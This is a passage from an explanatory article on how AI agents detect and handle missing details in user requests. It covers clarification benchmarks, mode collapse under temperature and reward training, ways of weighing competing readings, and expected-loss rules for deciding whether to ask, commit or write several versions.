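They also discarded requests that the deletion had turned into different but complete ones. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out perfectly without giving the person what they wanted. An agent can't detect that kind of gap from the shortened request, however carefully it reads.

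The finished benchmark has 285 shortened tasks. The table shows results for the 100 from MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs passed. In the last two columns, the agent could use a tool to question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, could ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
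| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(Pu and colleagues also give a figure of 77% for Gemini 3 Pro with the tool, in a separate breakdown.)

Asking restored roughly half or more of the lost success, but no model recovered all of it. The tool helped less on the other benchmarks. For office work, average success across models fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%. For code repair, it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%, but models differed widely. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

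These figures don't show how often real requests fail, because the researchers chose the mix of gaps. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks have outcome-critical gaps. On those, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without the tool for asking questions and 70% with it. On tasks with benign gaps, it succeeded 90% of the time without the tool. The figures also count a task as a success if any of three runs passes, so they overstate how often an agent would succeed for someone who runs the task once.

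The wording around a gap affects whether agents notice it. In a trial on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when details were deleted, but only 19.2% when they were replaced with vague phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, while deletions may let them see that something is missing. The worker's "old" is one such vague phrase.

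Agents seem to have some sense of which gaps matter, although the evidence doesn't separate this from their willingness to interrupt. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions in a live session, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The gain in partial credit from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. The average number of questions per run ranged from 0.99 for outcome-critical gaps with the waiting user to 0.22 for benign gaps with the executive.

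Models that asked more questions did not always ask better ones. A language model that graded the questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked for clarification, the highest rate of the five models. GPT-5.2 also had the smallest gain in success per question on MCP-Atlas, although its total gain was among the largest.

### Gaps that a model fills correctly

Many gaps are harmless because the model's default happens to be what the person wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the other ten. They then checked how often the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met each requirement.

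In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Someone who tries a prompt on a few examples could easily miss a failure to meet a conditional requirement, because the condition may not come up.

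These correct guesses were also unstable. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When a model was updated, the rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

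Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either. As Yang and colleagues added more requirements to a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. So it makes sense to leave out what the model already does by default, but a test that finds a gap harmless holds only for the model and prompt tested. A developer who relies on the default has to repeat the test when either one changes. Newer models may guess better, but an update can still change a default that the prompt doesn't state.

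### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Repeated answers to the same request may differ for reasons other than ambiguity. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates three sources of uncertainty: ambiguity in the input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how it generates text. Asking the person helps only with the first. An office worker can explain what they meant by "clean up" but probably can't tell an agent how the archive software works.

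Nahum and colleagues try to isolate the first source by leaving out the answers. A model lists possible clarifications of a question, merges those that mean the same thing, and measures the entropy over the remaining readings. For example, "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American show. A model that knows only one of the end dates might give it for both, so comparing answers would hide the ambiguity. Comparing answers could also make a clear question look ambiguous, because the model might answer two wordings of the same reading differently.

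They score each method by how often it gives an ambiguous question a higher uncertainty score than a clear one, where 50% is chance. Measuring readings scored 63.3%, and measuring answers scored 60.9%. The improvement is small and neither method is reliable, but the new one generated 4 to 26 times less text.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, found that resampling did even worse on open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, averaging 53% to 59% on the same scale. A common alternative is to have a model rephrase the question several ways and see whether the answers change. They argue that this can remove the ambiguity before it is measured, because the model tends to settle on one reading before rephrasing. They instead made small mechanical changes to the question, such as swapping a word for a synonym or "who" for "which person", which raised the average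 to between 61% and 64%.

For agents, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates doubt about the request from doubt about the action. An agent that reports a single confidence score may give a low one because the next step is hard or because the request is unclear. Matsnev's prompt asks for two scores at every step. One is the agent's confidence that its next action will help. The other is its uncertainty about the request, for which the prompt defines three points:

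- 0: the request settles everything that matters.
- 0.5: it leaves open at least one choice on which the person probably has a preference.
- 1: critical details are missing.

The agent gives the second score before it chooses an action, and has to ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or more.

Matsnev tested this with five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. Performance was scored with F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it caught. Using the two scores instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 for household tasks.

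These gains look less impressive when compared with always asking for clarification. Because half of the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. The average scores were lower than that for shopping and about the same for household tasks. Some models did better than average. On household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's requests for clarification were justified, but it caught only 48% of the incomplete requests. For shopping, it caught about 11%.

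The extra score may also make agents worse at the task itself. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, the success rate was 28.6% with the single score and 27.0% with both, a difference small enough to be chance. But on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites with no details removed, the success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In tasks that agents failed only when they had to give both scores, Matsnev found that the agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action.

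## Listing the possible readings and weighing them

Once an agent knows that a gap matters, it needs a list of the possible readings and a rough probability for each. The easiest method is to run the request many times, treat each distinct result as a reading, and use its share of the runs as its probability, but this tends to make the agent overconfident. Models tend to be mode-seeking, which means they produce the most probable reading more often than people mean it, so other readings turn up too rarely or not at all. An analyst who fills each gap only once is overconfident to the same degree.

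### Why samples favour one reading

Suppose 60% of workers who type "Clean up the old report files" want the drafts archived and 40% want them deleted, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities from ordinary text. Several later steps can still skew its answers.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and picks each from a list of probabilities. Developers can sharpen or flatten that list with a setting called temperature. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the formula as

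p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

where p(v) is the original probability of token v, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the choice between archiving and deleting comes down to a single token, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. At 0.2 the split is 88% to 12%, and at 0 the model always archives.

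Developers have a good reason to sharpen the list. Aboulalaâ points out that if implausible tokens together have a 3% probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Many systems therefore also exclude unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, the model picks only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. At that threshold, a 60/40 split is unaffected, but a 92/8 split becomes 100/0 because the leading option reaches the threshold by itself.

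Reward training can produce a split like that. In this stage, a model generates responses, receives a score for each, and changes in whatever direction raises the scores, which often come from a second model that predicts human ratings. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from a known formula for the result of this training if it works perfectly:

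π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for response y, R(y) is the reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the average of log(π/π₀), which measures the drift. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that setting the derivative to zero for each response gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, which is the same formula in logarithms.

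With two readings, only the difference in reward matters. If β is 0.05 and archiving scores 0.1 higher than deleting, the odds become

(0.6/0.4) × exp(0.1/0.05) = 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.1

or about 92/8. If deleting had the same small edge, the model would delete about 83% of the time, so reward training can replace one default with another as well as strengthen it. If the two scored the same, the split would stay at 60/40 however small the penalty was.

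An edge can arise even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose each rater gives 1 to a response that does what they would have wanted and 0 to one that doesn't, and the raters divide 60/40 like the workers. Archiving then earns 0.6 on average and deleting 0.4, and that edge of 0.2 produces a split of about 99/1. The training has worked as intended, since archiving does please more people. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of variety to the objective itself, not to a failure to reach it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to maximising average reward and says the penalty only counteracts it.

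*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves some probability on every option the starting model could have chosen. But with a penalty weight of 0.001, an edge of 0.1 makes the odds about 4 × 10⁴³ to 1, so this guarantee may matter very little.

Raters may also favour one of two equally good responses because its text is more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. They measured how typical each response was by the probability a model without reward training gave it. More typical responses tended to get higher helpfulness scores, and this was true for both models they used to measure typicality. This result isn't conclusive, because a more typical response may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct one.

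*Verbalized Sampling* shows that if typicality adds α × log π₀(y) to the reward, training raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, this squares them, so two equally useful readings go from 60/40 to 69/31, the same shift as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The two effects multiply, so sampling at that temperature from a model that already favours archiving by 92/8 gives about 99/1.

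### Readings a model has lost and readings it doesn't choose

If a model's samples cover only a few readings of a request, the model may have lost the others, so that it can't act on them even when something calls for them. Or it may still be able to use them but never choose them without a reason. A developer can bring out an unused reading with a better prompt, but has to get a lost one from more training or another source.

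These are hard to tell apart with ordinary requests, because nobody has a complete list of the valid answers. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, therefore used puzzles for which they knew every solution. In each of 72 symbolic puzzles, five items are matched one-to-one with five values, and exclusions such as "E1 is not in V2" leave two, four or six valid arrangements. They also took 48 ordinary-language logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and removed clues until two, three or four solutions remained. They gave each puzzle 32 times to four open-weight models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-120b, and stated in the prompt that any valid solution would do.

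| Puzzles | Share of valid answers taken by the default | Share expected from an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, 2 solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Symbolic, 6 solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| ZebraLogic, 4 solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

The default is the valid answer a model gives most often. The last column is higher than 50%, 17% and 25% because, in 32 tries, one solution usually appears more often than the others by chance.

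Hou and Tang then added clues that left only one solution. On the symbolic puzzles, the three models in this test produced that solution 95% to 100% of the time on average, including solutions they had given in only 4% to 10% of their answers without the clues. Success on ZebraLogic was lower, at 77% to 100%, but the models reached other solutions about as reliably as the default. When an earlier answer stayed in the conversation, one model repeated it 15 to 33 percentage points more often, but its success with clues for the remaining solutions changed by less than 1 point.

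So these alternatives weren't lost. But a clue makes a puzzle easier, so the test doesn't show that the models considered the other solutions when they answered freely.

Hou and Tang could partly predict which solution would be the default. The models behaved as if they filled in the item with the fewest remaining options first, tried values in the order the prompt listed them, and stopped at the first complete solution. In new puzzles where this rule and a simple search by name led to different solutions, 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers matched the rule and 11% to 16% matched the search by name. When the prompt listed the values and their exclusions in reverse order, the share of answers giving the solution favoured by the new order rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. An agent's choice between "archive" and "delete" could similarly depend on which comes first in its list of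 tools, but that would need its own test.

A model can have a strong default without reward training. Hou and Tang examined three training stages of another model, Olmo 3 7B Think, and found that the default accounted for 64% of valid answers after the model had learned from example responses but before any training on preferences or rewards. Reward training may still narrow answers further in other settings.

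The puzzles are small, and none of the four models is close to the strongest of late 2026. Newer models show the same pattern with the meaning of a word. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested them on circular rules that use "not". Suppose one benefit is payable if a second isn't, and the second is payable if the first isn't. These rules have two consistent solutions, each with one benefit payable. The first benefit is payable on a lenient reading, which requires only one solution to allow it, but not on a strict reading, which requires both. A third reading leaves the answer undefined.

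When the prompt didn't specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer to all 120 sets of rules. When it named one of four readings, both models followed it every time. Of three smaller open-weight models, the best followed the named reading 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the reading, and the weakest 31% to 67%. Some readings seem to be partly lost in these smaller models. A developer can check an agent the same way, by stating each reading in full and seeing whether the agent carries it out.

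### Why a second model may not help

An agent could ask another model for readings that the first one missed, but different models often default to the same reading. On Hou and Tang's symbolic puzzles, pairs of the three main models shared a default 63% to 81% of the time. The rate would have been about 30% if one model in each pair had chosen evenly among the possible readings.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar overlap on open-ended requests such as slogans and product descriptions. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests. They scored how close two responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3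 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. For scale, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, though they add that it isn't a matched baseline. Any two responses to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence therefore remains, but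 much less than the original comparison suggests.

They also disagree about the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 750 responses from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5%, a weaver in 13.6%, and rarer comparisons such as a train, a glacier and a candle. Of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used a weaver.

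Both teams therefore found one dominant answer, but they can't say whether people would vary more, since people have long favoured the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Hou and Tang cite a 2026 comparison by Wang, Insulla and Montanari that includes people. On puzzles with three to eight solutions, models' answers were less varied than people's and more alike from one model to another.

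The tail contains the alternatives, so it matters for an agent that needs a list of readings. Much of the tail came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of one. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and most of the tail disappeared. Asking one model for several readings may therefore be more useful than asking several models for one each.

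### Getting a wider list

Hou and Tang measured what several changes to a prompt do to the range of answers. Their measure, breadth, is the effective number of solutions in use as a share of all valid ones:

breadth = 1 / (B × Σ q²)

where B is the number of valid solutions and q is each solution's share of the valid answers. If a puzzle has six solutions, breadth is 100% when the answers divide evenly and 17% when they are all the same. The table gives the change in percentage points from the ordinary prompt, across the models tested.

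| Change | Breadth, symbolic puzzles | Breadth, ZebraLogic | Largest average loss of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle how the prompt presents the puzzle | +28 to +39 | +13 to +26 | 4.0 |
| Specify a random search order | +26 to +42 | +11 to +24 | under 3 |
| Tell the model to choose at random | −2 to +2 | +1 to +5 | – |
| Raise the temperature by 0.25 | +2 to +9 | up to +9 | 8.7 |
| Tell the model to list solutions, then pick one at random | −10 to +23 | – | 19.9 |

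On puzzles with six solutions, shuffling raised Qwen3-1.7B's breadth from 41% to 77%, equivalent to using about 4.6 of the solutions instead of 2.5. Telling a model to choose at random does little, probably because it still works through the puzzle in the same order and reaches the same solution first. Shuffling also made answers to the ZebraLogic puzzles only 2% to 6% longer, compared with 14% to 72% for specifying a search order.

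A short request has few parts to reorder, but an agent can reorder the files, tools and earlier messages it reads with the request. It can also prompt the model for several readings at once, without acting on any of them. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee produced the same joke each time, while one request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of request made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time.

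The benefit may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with simply asking for all the answers and judged it no better and possibly worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

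Changing the wording of the prompt helps less clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one that told models to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. With their strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many responses could not be classified. An agent that rejects obvious readings of a request may likewise end up with far-fetched ones.

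None of these methods gives reliable probabilities. Hou and Tang treat an even spread as ideal because all the solutions to a puzzle are equally good, but the readings of a request are rarely equally likely. If an agent archives in half of its runs after shuffling, we learn how many arrangements of the context lead to archiving, but not how many workers want it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) raises the same concern about using models to simulate survey respondents. Reordering the options moves a model's answers towards an even split, which may be no closer to what people think. So it makes sense to use shuffling to find readings and another method to weigh them.

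### Weighing the readings

Language models seem better at finding readings than at weighing them. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) built systems in which language models suggested and evaluated alternative wordings or meanings, and fixed rules combined the results. The models consistently made suitable suggestions. Their evaluations were reasonable as intuitive judgements but weaker when the task called for a precise theoretical measure.

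The weight a model gives each possible reading can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the person. In an informal test described in *Introducing RoséBench*, Kucharski gave models 100 statements about a "rose", which could mean the flower or be a misspelling of "rosé", and asked how many were about wine. Some models were much more likely than others to interpret the statements as being about wine. When the list began with clear statements about flowers and ended with ambiguous ones about wine, many models estimated about 30, the correct number. When he reversed the order, their estimates changed greatly.

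It is safer to break the judgement into parts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reading, given that the person left a detail out, is proportional to

P(reading) × P(leaving the detail out | reading)

The second factor determines what an agent can infer from an omission. Suppose again that 60% of workers want archiving and 40% want deletion. The table shows what an agent should conclude from a request that specifies neither, under three assumptions about which workers leave out their preference.

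| Assumption | Archivers who leave it out | Deleters who leave it out | Archive/delete, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving is normal here, so most people who want deletion mention it | 90% | 45% | 75/25 |
| People leave it out equally often whatever they want | 90% | 90% | 60/40 |
| People who want deletion don't realise there is another option | 45% | 90% | 43/57 |

Every row starts at 60/40 in favor of archiving. Silence makes archiving even more likely in the top row, but in the bottom row it makes deletion the more likely reading. An agent that always treats silence as evidence for the usual option would get the bottom row wrong.

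The middle row covers details the person never thought of. A worker who has never heard of a rule about keeping drafts for two years will leave it out of the request whether or not the office has one. The omission is therefore no evidence that the rule doesn't exist, and the agent has to look it up or rely on how common such rules are. The same applies when a colleague still needs a draft and the worker doesn't know that.

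It therefore helps to ask whether the person would have known to mention the detail if they had wanted something unusual. People usually would for things they choose deliberately, such as the format of a document, but often wouldn't for side effects, other people's needs and rare conditions. The percentages in the table are invented, and an agent will seldom have real ones. But it can estimate the last column directly by recording what people turned out to want after leaving a detail out.

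### Learning what one person's silence means

The same omission can mean different things from different people. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn this in a game where they build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, an instruction to stack two more blocks, given after "Stack three blue blocks", suggests that the new ones should also be blue.

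Each model worked with two simulated speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who each gave 20 instructions and left something out of 12 of them. The natural inference about what was missing was correct in all 12 of Pia's cases but only 4 of Lisa's. After every attempt, the model saw the structure that the speaker had wanted.

All three models drew the inference without being told to. With Pia, GPT-5.1 followed it 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 followed it 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%. Following it isn't necessarily a mistake, since a guess that is right a third of the time may still be the best one available. But the model should be much less confident in such a guess. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1's average confidence in these cases was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower,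 and Claude's was only 0.1 lower.

A second experiment replaced the ratings with an option to ask a question. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Under this scoring, it was always worth asking about Lisa's omissions but never about Pia's.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
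| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1, which had shown the largest drop in confidence, almost never asked. Gemini and Claude asked both speakers about equally often. These averages give total scores of about 184 for GPT-5.1, 166 for Gemini and 225 for Claude. An agent that built without errors would have scored 240 by always following the inference, and 340 by following it with Pia and asking Lisa about every omission.

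In a related experiment, people did adjust how often they asked questions, even though they got no answers. Those who asked at least one question asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

Gemini also had trouble adjusting in the other direction. When Lisa came first, it kept treating Pia's omissions as suspect, although Pia had given it no reason to. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models answered that Lisa left out details more often. Both speakers had left out the same number of details but differed in how often the obvious guess was right.

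## Deciding whether to commit, ask or keep several readings open

An agent can't choose an action from the probabilities of the readings alone, because some mistakes are much worse than others. It also needs a loss for each action under each reading, which is a number for how bad it would be to have taken that action if the person meant that reading. The agent multiplies each loss by the probability of the reading, adds up the results, and takes the action with the smallest total:

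expected loss of a = Σ P(r) × L(a, r)

Here P(r) is the probability of reading r, and L(a, r) is the loss from taking action a when the person meant r. Asking is also an action, and its loss is the same under every reading because it takes some of the person's time and attention whatever they meant. Losses can be measured in minutes, money or an arbitrary point scale, as long as every action uses the same unit.

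### When the likeliest reading is the wrong one to act on

Suppose that in this office, "Clean up the old report files" has a 60% chance of meaning "delete them" and a 40% chance of meaning "archive them". If the agent deletes drafts that the worker wanted to keep, someone may have to write them again, so this mistake has a loss of 50. If it archives drafts that the worker wanted gone, the worker only has to delete them later, so the loss is 2. Asking has a loss of 1 and, we assume for now, always gets a correct answer.

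| Action | Worker meant delete (60%) | Worker meant archive (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Archive | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should ask. If the worker is in a meeting and asking would carry a loss of 2, the agent should archive instead. It should not delete in either case, even though the worker most likely meant that, because deleting has an expected loss almost 17 times as high as archiving.

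Enough certainty would justify deletion. If p is the probability that the worker meant deletion, the expected loss is 50 × (1 − p) for deleting and 2 × p for archiving. If asking a question has a loss of 1, the agent should archive when p is below 50%, ask when it is between 50% and 98%, and delete only above 98%. If asking has a loss of 2, it is never the best choice, and the agent should switch from archiving to deleting at about 96%.

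### What a question is worth

The calculation is simpler when there are two readings and both mistakes are equally bad. If the likelier reading has probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, then committing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Asking is better when c is smaller than that, which means when

p < 1 − c/L

If a wrong guess is 10 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure of its reading. If a wrong guess is 100 times as bad, it should be at least 99% sure before guessing. If a wrong guess is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. With two possible readings, asking is then never better than guessing, because the likelier reading always has a probability of at least 50%.

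This formula can mislead an agent that has a safer action available. If a wrong guess carries a loss of 50 and asking carries a loss of 2, the threshold is 96%, so an agent that is 60% sure the user wants deletion would ask. But it could do better by archiving, which the formula leaves out.

Decision theorists use a more general measure, the value of information, which is the expected loss of the best action now minus the expected loss of the best action after learning the answer. For the report files, the best action without an answer is to archive them. That has an expected loss of 1.2, which a correct answer would reduce to 0, so the answer is worth 1.2 and the agent should ask only if asking causes a smaller loss. If deleting were the only alternative to asking, the answer would be worth 20.

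An answer is worth less when it may be wrong. Suppose the worker replies in a hurry and the reply matches what they want only 90% of the time. If the reply is "delete", the probability that they want deletion rises from 60% to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54/0.58, or about 93%

This is still below the 96% at which deleting becomes better than archiving, so the agent would archive after either reply and asking has no value. Replies would have to be right more than about 94% of the time for a "delete" reply to change what the agent does. They may be that accurate if the question names the files and warns that deletion is permanent, but may not be if the question is vague.

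The agent must also be able to use the answer; otherwise it shouldn't ask, even if the question wouldn't burden the user. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) therefore defines the task as finding requests that the model gets wrong but would get right with a clarification. When Zhang and Choi gave a small Llama 2 model clarifications for ambiguous English sentences, the share of cases in which it preferred the intended French translation fell from 50% to 43.2%. They attribute this to the model's weak translation ability.

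Measures of uncertainty such as entropy leave out the stakes. Suppose an agent is choosing between two equally likely archive folders, and picking the wrong one causes a loss of 0.1. The entropy is at its maximum of 0.69, but an answer from the worker would reduce the expected loss by only 0.05. Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that the worker wants deletion, a wrong deletion causes a loss of 50, and no safer action is available. The entropy is only 0.20, but an answer would reduce the expected loss by 2.5, 50 times as much.

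Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a measure of this kind to train a model that asks questions for an agent. They score a question by how much the exchange raises the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the person's true goal. Asking nothing scores zero. On simulated customer-service tasks, the trained model raised agents' success rate by 3.7% while adding an average of 0.3 steps. The score rewards a question for revealing part of the goal even if a mistake about that part would have mattered little. A developer who knows the loss from each mistake could weight the score by it.

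### When a second version is cheaper than a question

For many requests, a wrong guess by the agent does little harm. Suppose a researcher asks for a summary of a paper without specifying the audience. The summary has an 80% chance of being for colleagues and a 20% chance of being for the public. If the agent writes for the wrong audience, the researcher has to request another version, which we count as a loss of 3.

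Committing to colleagues has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. Asking has a loss of 1. The agent could also write both versions and label them, for a loss of 0.4, because the researcher must look through more text to find the right one. Writing both is therefore the best choice, and asking is the worst.

The choice depends on how much time and effort a second version adds. A reader can skip a second paragraph in a few seconds, but a second ten-page report takes longer to produce and makes the response harder to use. In the table, the penalty for a second version rises to 1.5 and the other penalties stay the same.

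| Action | Second version costs 0.4, 80/20 split | Second version costs 1.5, 80/20 split | Second version costs 1.5, 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write for colleagues | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write both | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best choice | Write both | Write for colleagues | Ask |

With the 80/20 split, a second version is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 0.6, but with an even split its penalty only has to be lower than that of asking a question.

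The agent can't handle the report files this way, because it can't both delete and keep the same draft. But archiving has some of the same benefit. The agent can still delete the draft later, so archiving it by mistake does little harm.

### An email assistant from the 1990s

Developers applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software in which a person and an automated assistant share control. Several concern uncertainty about what the person wants. The assistant should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, ask about important uncertainties while considering whether a question would interrupt the person needlessly, and limit the harm from poor guesses.

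Horvitz illustrates the principles with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

He uses utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, where this section uses losses. To choose between acting and doing nothing, LookOut needs four of them, because it may act or not and the person may want the service or not. Setting the expected utilities of the two choices equal gives the probability p* above which acting is better. If b is the benefit of acting when the person wants the service, and h is the harm of acting when they don't, the result is

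p* = h / (b + h)

For example, if opening the calendar saves 3 points of effort when the person wants it and wastes 1 when they don't, LookOut should open it whenever the probability that they want it is above 25%. If the person is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window wastes 3, the threshold rises to 50%. Horvitz also notes that the threshold can be lower on a larger screen, because the window hides less, and when the person is in a hurry, because they lose more if LookOut does nothing.

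The option to ask adds a second threshold. LookOut does nothing at low probabilities, asks at intermediate ones and acts at high ones. The agent with the report files follows a similar pattern: it archives below 50%, asks between 50% and 98%, and acts above 98%.

Another option, from Horvitz's eighth principle, is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut detected that a message was about a meeting but couldn't identify the day, it displayed the most relevant week and let the person choose. Similarly, an agent could do the part of the task that both readings share by listing the old drafts for the worker to review.

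### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains an informal version of the same rule. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. It should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask only if still uncertain. Usually it should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result. When it acts as an agent and the goal is unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

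OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the main changes, which include clearer guidance on false premises and relationships with teenagers. None of the main changes concerns ambiguous requests, though the notes also mention other small changes.

The October text includes several examples. The last column below explains each in terms of expected loss, since OpenAI gives no probabilities or losses.

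| Request | What the model should do | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | One city is likelier, and a wrong guess wastes little time |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless the context points to one | Several teams are plausible |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories | A generic card is of little use under any reading |
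| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offer to show the newsletters first and archive the emails | Mistakes are hard to undo |

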